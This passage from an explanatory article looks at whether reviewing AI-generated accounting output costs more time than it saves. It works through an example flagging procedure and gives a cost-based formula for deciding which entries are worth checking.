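Checking can take as long as the work itself. Oliver's *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?* cites figures from Sage, an accounting software company, showing that almost half of finance professionals spend over 15 hours a week reviewing AI output, and 19% spend over 30. Choi and Xie estimated that extensive AI users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry. These figures cover different people and tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they show how easily review could use up the time saved.

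Suppose an accountant would need one minute for each of 300 transactions, or five hours. With the procedure, the accountant spends 15 minutes setting it up, 60 minutes on a random sample of 30 passed entries, and five minutes on each flagged entry. The procedure saves time only if it flags fewer than 45 entries, or 15% of the total. The imaginary procedure in the last table flagged 15% of the clean records if no record was flagged twice, so it would save no time even before counting the time spent on real errors.

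Most of those false alarms came from the check for wrong accounts. If the company applied that check only to the largest fifth of transactions, and the alarms were evenly spread, about 5% of clean records would be flagged. Reviewing them would take a little over two and a half hours, plus the time for real errors. However, wrong accounts among the smaller transactions would go unchecked.

To decide where to draw the line, a company can compare what a check costs with the loss it is likely to prevent:

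smallest loss worth checking for = cost of the check / (chance of an error × recall)

If checking an entry costs 10.00, 2% of entries are wrong and the check catches 80% of those errors, it pays for itself when an undetected error would cost at least 625.00. If it catches only 40%, the threshold is 1,250.00. Automated checks cost almost nothing per entry once written, so they can run on every entry. People should spend their time on entries where a mistake would be expensive.

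The amount is only a rough guide to what an error will cost. Posting an 89.90 subscription to the wrong account once costs little, but a rule that puts it there repeats the error every month. A wrong opening balance affects every later month, as it did in AccountingBench. Figures that release a payment, go into a tax return or appear in a published report are worth checking even when they are small, because the company may not be able to take them back. For the remaining small entries, the random sample is usually enough to show whether errors are becoming more common.
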